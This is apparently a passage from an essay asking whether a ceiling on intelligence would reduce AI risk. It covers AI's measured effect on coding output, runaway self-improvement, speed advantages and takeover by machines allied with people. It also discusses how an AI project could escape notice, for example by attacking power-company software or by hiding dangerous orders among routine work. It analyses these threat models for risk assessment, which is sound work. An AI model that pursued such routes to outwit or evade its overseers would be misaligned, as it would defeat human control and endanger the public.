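These results probably understate the gain somewhat, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. But many of the extra commits may be trivial, in which case AI raised useful work by far less than 180 per cent. The elasticity would then be misleading, because it rests on the assumption that gains are lost in checking, when some of them may never have existed.

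The new software hasn't attracted more users either. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app stores and found more new apps in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any. Perhaps the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. People also have limited time to use apps, and faster programming doesn't change that.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller effect across programmers generally. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of new Python functions (small blocks of code) in the United States. This had raised programmers' output, measured by their contributions online, by only 3.6 per cent. The estimate covers people who hardly use AI as well as enthusiasts, so it doesn't contradict the larger figures.

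All this fits the idea that other inputs limit what more intelligence can achieve. But the scarce input here is human attention, which machines might be able to replace. If AI systems could check and release software as reliably as people do, the limit in the model would disappear. Reviewing code is a kind of thinking, so the present bottleneck is partly evidence that AI isn't yet good enough at it. The limit on a carpenter's carving or a chemist's reaction is different, because thinking alone can't do the physical work.

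### What a ceiling would change about the risk

The participant in the 2023 thread concluded that if intelligence has a ceiling, runaway self-improvement would be unlikely, AI might be unable to outwit humanity as a whole, and dangerous projects would give some warning. Each conclusion might change if the ceiling applies to single minds but not to large numbers of fast ones.

**Runaway self-improvement.** The participant is right that if no mind can be much better than the best human, Good's chain of ever more intelligent machines soon stops.

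But machines could still improve in other ways. Suppose AI researchers find a way to run themselves on half the computing power. The same data centre can now hold twice as many of them, and the larger team may find the next saving sooner. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the hardware stays the same and nothing else holds the researchers back, each doubling of research takes

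2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until the programs are nearly as efficient as they can be. With *r* at 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer, and progress slows down. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *r*.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. This slows them down, because training uses a lot of expensive hardware and often takes weeks. A million Einsteins would spend much of their time waiting for results. The post therefore predicts that the change will take years or even decades, giving people time to practise managing machines slightly smarter than themselves. That is plausible while chips are scarce, but less so once machines can help design and build them. A ceiling on single minds makes an explosion in the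 quality of thinking unlikely, but the amount of thinking could still increase rapidly.

**Outwitting humanity.** A ceiling on single minds would help people in one way. If a machine's plan couldn't go far beyond what the best human could think of, experts who saw it could probably understand it.

But they might not understand it in time. In chess, we can measure the effect of speed alone by giving one of two identical copies of a program more time to think. Doubling the time has typically added about 50 rating points, although the gain shrinks in slow games, most of which are drawn anyway. At 50 points per doubling, a copy that thinks a hundred times faster is about 330 points stronger and would score about 87 per cent against the slower copy, even though both understand chess equally well.

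History also shows that people of equal intelligence can be very unequal in power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and within two and a half years the Aztec capital had fallen. The Spaniards had steel, horses and tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population. Machines no more intelligent than us could defeat us if they had better weapons or won over enough human allies.

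Humans would still control the power stations and data centres at first, and they could use other AI systems to watch for trouble. Machines that depended on human workers to keep the electricity on would have good reason not to start a fight. But these advantages come from what people own and how well they organise themselves, so a limit on intelligence doesn't guarantee them. The participant's conclusion holds for a single machine thinking at human speed, but not for millions of fast ones that can work together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei says that the systems he described in 2024 would be enough to raise concerns for civilisation, and their main advantages over a human genius were speed and number.

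Limits from other inputs give the participant more reason to hope for a warning. Anything that needs tonnes of metal, a new factory or years of trials is hard to hide and slow to finish. Secrecy itself can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

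Flyorov knew what to look for, and the bomb took another three years. Machines could shorten that time. If a project takes human experts four years of thinking and six of building, machines that think a hundred times faster would still need six years and two weeks. But a ten-year project that is all thinking, such as finding the weak points in every power company's software, would take them about five weeks, and there would be no building site to photograph.

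Even a visible project might not alarm anyone. Companies and governments want AI systems to work on fusion, new drugs and better robots, so an AI system that ordered laboratory equipment would usually be doing assigned work. Inspectors would have to tell dangerous orders from harmless ones, possibly among thousands a day. The participant's hope is therefore strongest for large, slow and unusual projects, and weakest for those that need only computers or look like ordinary research.
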